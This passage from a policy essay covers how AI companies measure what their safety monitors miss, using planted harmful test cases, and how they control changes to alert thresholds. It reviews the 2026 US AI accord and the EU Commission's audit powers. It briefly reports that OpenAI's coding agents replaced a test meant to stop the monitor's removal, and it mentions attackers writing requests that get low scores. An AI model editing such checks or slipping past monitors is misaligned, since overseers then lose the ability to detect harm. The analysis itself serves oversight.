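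Sampling only between the two thresholds, where about 1 case in 300 is harmful, would take far fewer checks, since about 900 clean cases would rule out a rate that high. But one of the four misses scored below both thresholds, so this kind of sample could never find it. It would also miss an attacker who has learned to write requests that get very low scores.

A company can measure those misses by planting test cases that it knows are harmful. Out of 200 planted cases, a monitor that catches 90% would flag about 180 and one that catches 60% would flag about 120, a difference much too large to be chance. The number of test cases needed does not depend on how rare harm is in real traffic. However, the result applies only to attacks like the planted ones, so somebody has to keep inventing new attacks, as Apollo Research did for Claude Code, and hide them from the engineers who adjust the monitor.

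Researchers have other ways to concentrate on likely harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes making unsafe versions of a model that give harmful answers more often, and using them to estimate how often the original gives such answers. This measures the model's answers rather than the monitor's misses, but a company could apply the same principle by checking more of the cases that a second model flags as suspicious and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. OpenAI's LASER tool uses classifiers and reasoning models to choose valuable data for safety evaluation.

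### Which safeguards carry over

Change control from industrial alarm standards should transfer well to AI companies, because their thresholds and policies already exist as software and text. A company can automatically record who changed what and when. It should also keep every old version of a classifier so that it can re-score traffic with them later.

When agents write code, change control must also prevent an agent from approving its own changes or editing the tests that protect the monitor. The test that OpenAI's agents replaced was meant to prevent the monitor's removal. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has updated its automated reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require a documented case that monitoring is adequate for each category of work, and to stop any work that falls short. This rule would reverse the usual incentive, because a team in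 a hurry would have to get its monitoring right before it could proceed.

Separate authority over thresholds is harder to achieve. Someone responsible for a product's release date has a reason to underestimate misses, but someone responsible only for safety may ignore the harm from refusing thousands of legitimate requests. One solution is to let the product team propose a change, with evidence of its benefits, and have a separate team measure the misses and decide. A few engineers control the threshold, so this rule would affect far fewer people than a similar one in a hospital.

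Published override rates would be less useful on their own. As with doctors' overrides, a rising rate could mean that people have become careless or that the monitor has become worse. The rate would also leave out standing rules that stop prompts from appearing, which account for much of the overriding in AI systems. Companies would also need to publish the use of these rules and the share of planted cases that people and automated reviewers wrongly let through.

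Outsiders need access to check any of these figures. Commercial secrecy doesn't have to prevent this, because a company can share information confidentially with an auditor or regulator while keeping it from attackers and competitors. Both the United States and the European Union have begun to move toward this kind of confidential access.

### US internal-control standards due in January 2027

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

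The government and the companies have since set dates. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to have the board committee review compliance by then.

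None of the four layers mentions an alert threshold or a miss rate. The internal team and the external auditor are supposed to check that controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". A monitor whose threshold is far too high can pass that test if the company intended that setting. U.S. Bank's capped software, for example, operated as its managers intended. An auditor would have to ask whether the intended setting was acceptable, which requires evidence about what the monitor misses.

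Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. One auditor might test the threshold with planted attacks while another only confirms that the monitor is switched on. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and a shared minimum could stop each from using its rivals' looser settings to justify loosening its own. But Crowell & Moring warn that such cooperation may raise antitrust concerns.

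The January standards could still require a company to log each threshold change and the reason for it, run the same planted cases before and after the change, and set an end date for any change made under pressure. The auditor could then check that the company had followed these steps.

State law may eventually have more force. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has created a process to validate AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would include independent evaluation.

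### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has had legal powers over providers of the most advanced AI models since August 2, 2026. It says it can request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine companies up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

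*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. Evaluators may get access to source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything the company's own employees can reach. The European Commission can appoint independent experts and require the company to switch off logs that would record what evaluators do. If those logs stayed on, the company could see the test cases and adjust its monitor to catch them.

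The list of what the Commission may access does not specifically name monitoring software, and a classifier may be a separate program from the model it protects. Access to the hosting infrastructure would probably include the classifier in practice, and the Commission could also request records of threshold changes. It can therefore examine thresholds, but only if its officials think to ask about them.

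Companies that follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) report some relevant information without being asked. The Code is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose AI to comply with the EU's AI Act, and most of the relevant providers have signed it. It lists monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure. Signatories must describe all their safety measures and the limitations of each in a report to the European Commission's AI Office, generally without redactions. This partly solves the secrecy problem, since officials can learn about a monitor's weaknesses without the public learning them.

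The Code also calls for separate authority. A company can partly satisfy the Code's rule on responsibilities by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. But this applies to risk monitoring in general, and the executive does not have to personally approve changes to a classifier.

The weakest point is the trigger for updates. A signatory must reassess its safety framework early if its safeguards have become, or are likely to become, "materially less effective". It must revise its report on a model when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Several small threshold increases might each fall short of that standard, even if together they let through many more harmful requests. For a company's most capable models, the Code generally requires an updated report at least every six months, which could show the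 total change if it included miss rates. But the Code's rules on these reports do not specifically require a monitor's miss rate or a history of its thresholds.

The AI Office has workload problems of its own. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the experts who led the drafting of that part of the Code. They wrote that the Office's staff were excellent but too few, and constantly had urgent deadlines. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The European Commission says the Office will continue to rely first on technical discussions with companies and use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough. The Office could use them to ask each company for a dated list of threshold changes, with the share of planted cases caught before and after each one. Reading such a list would take far less staff time than evaluating a model.
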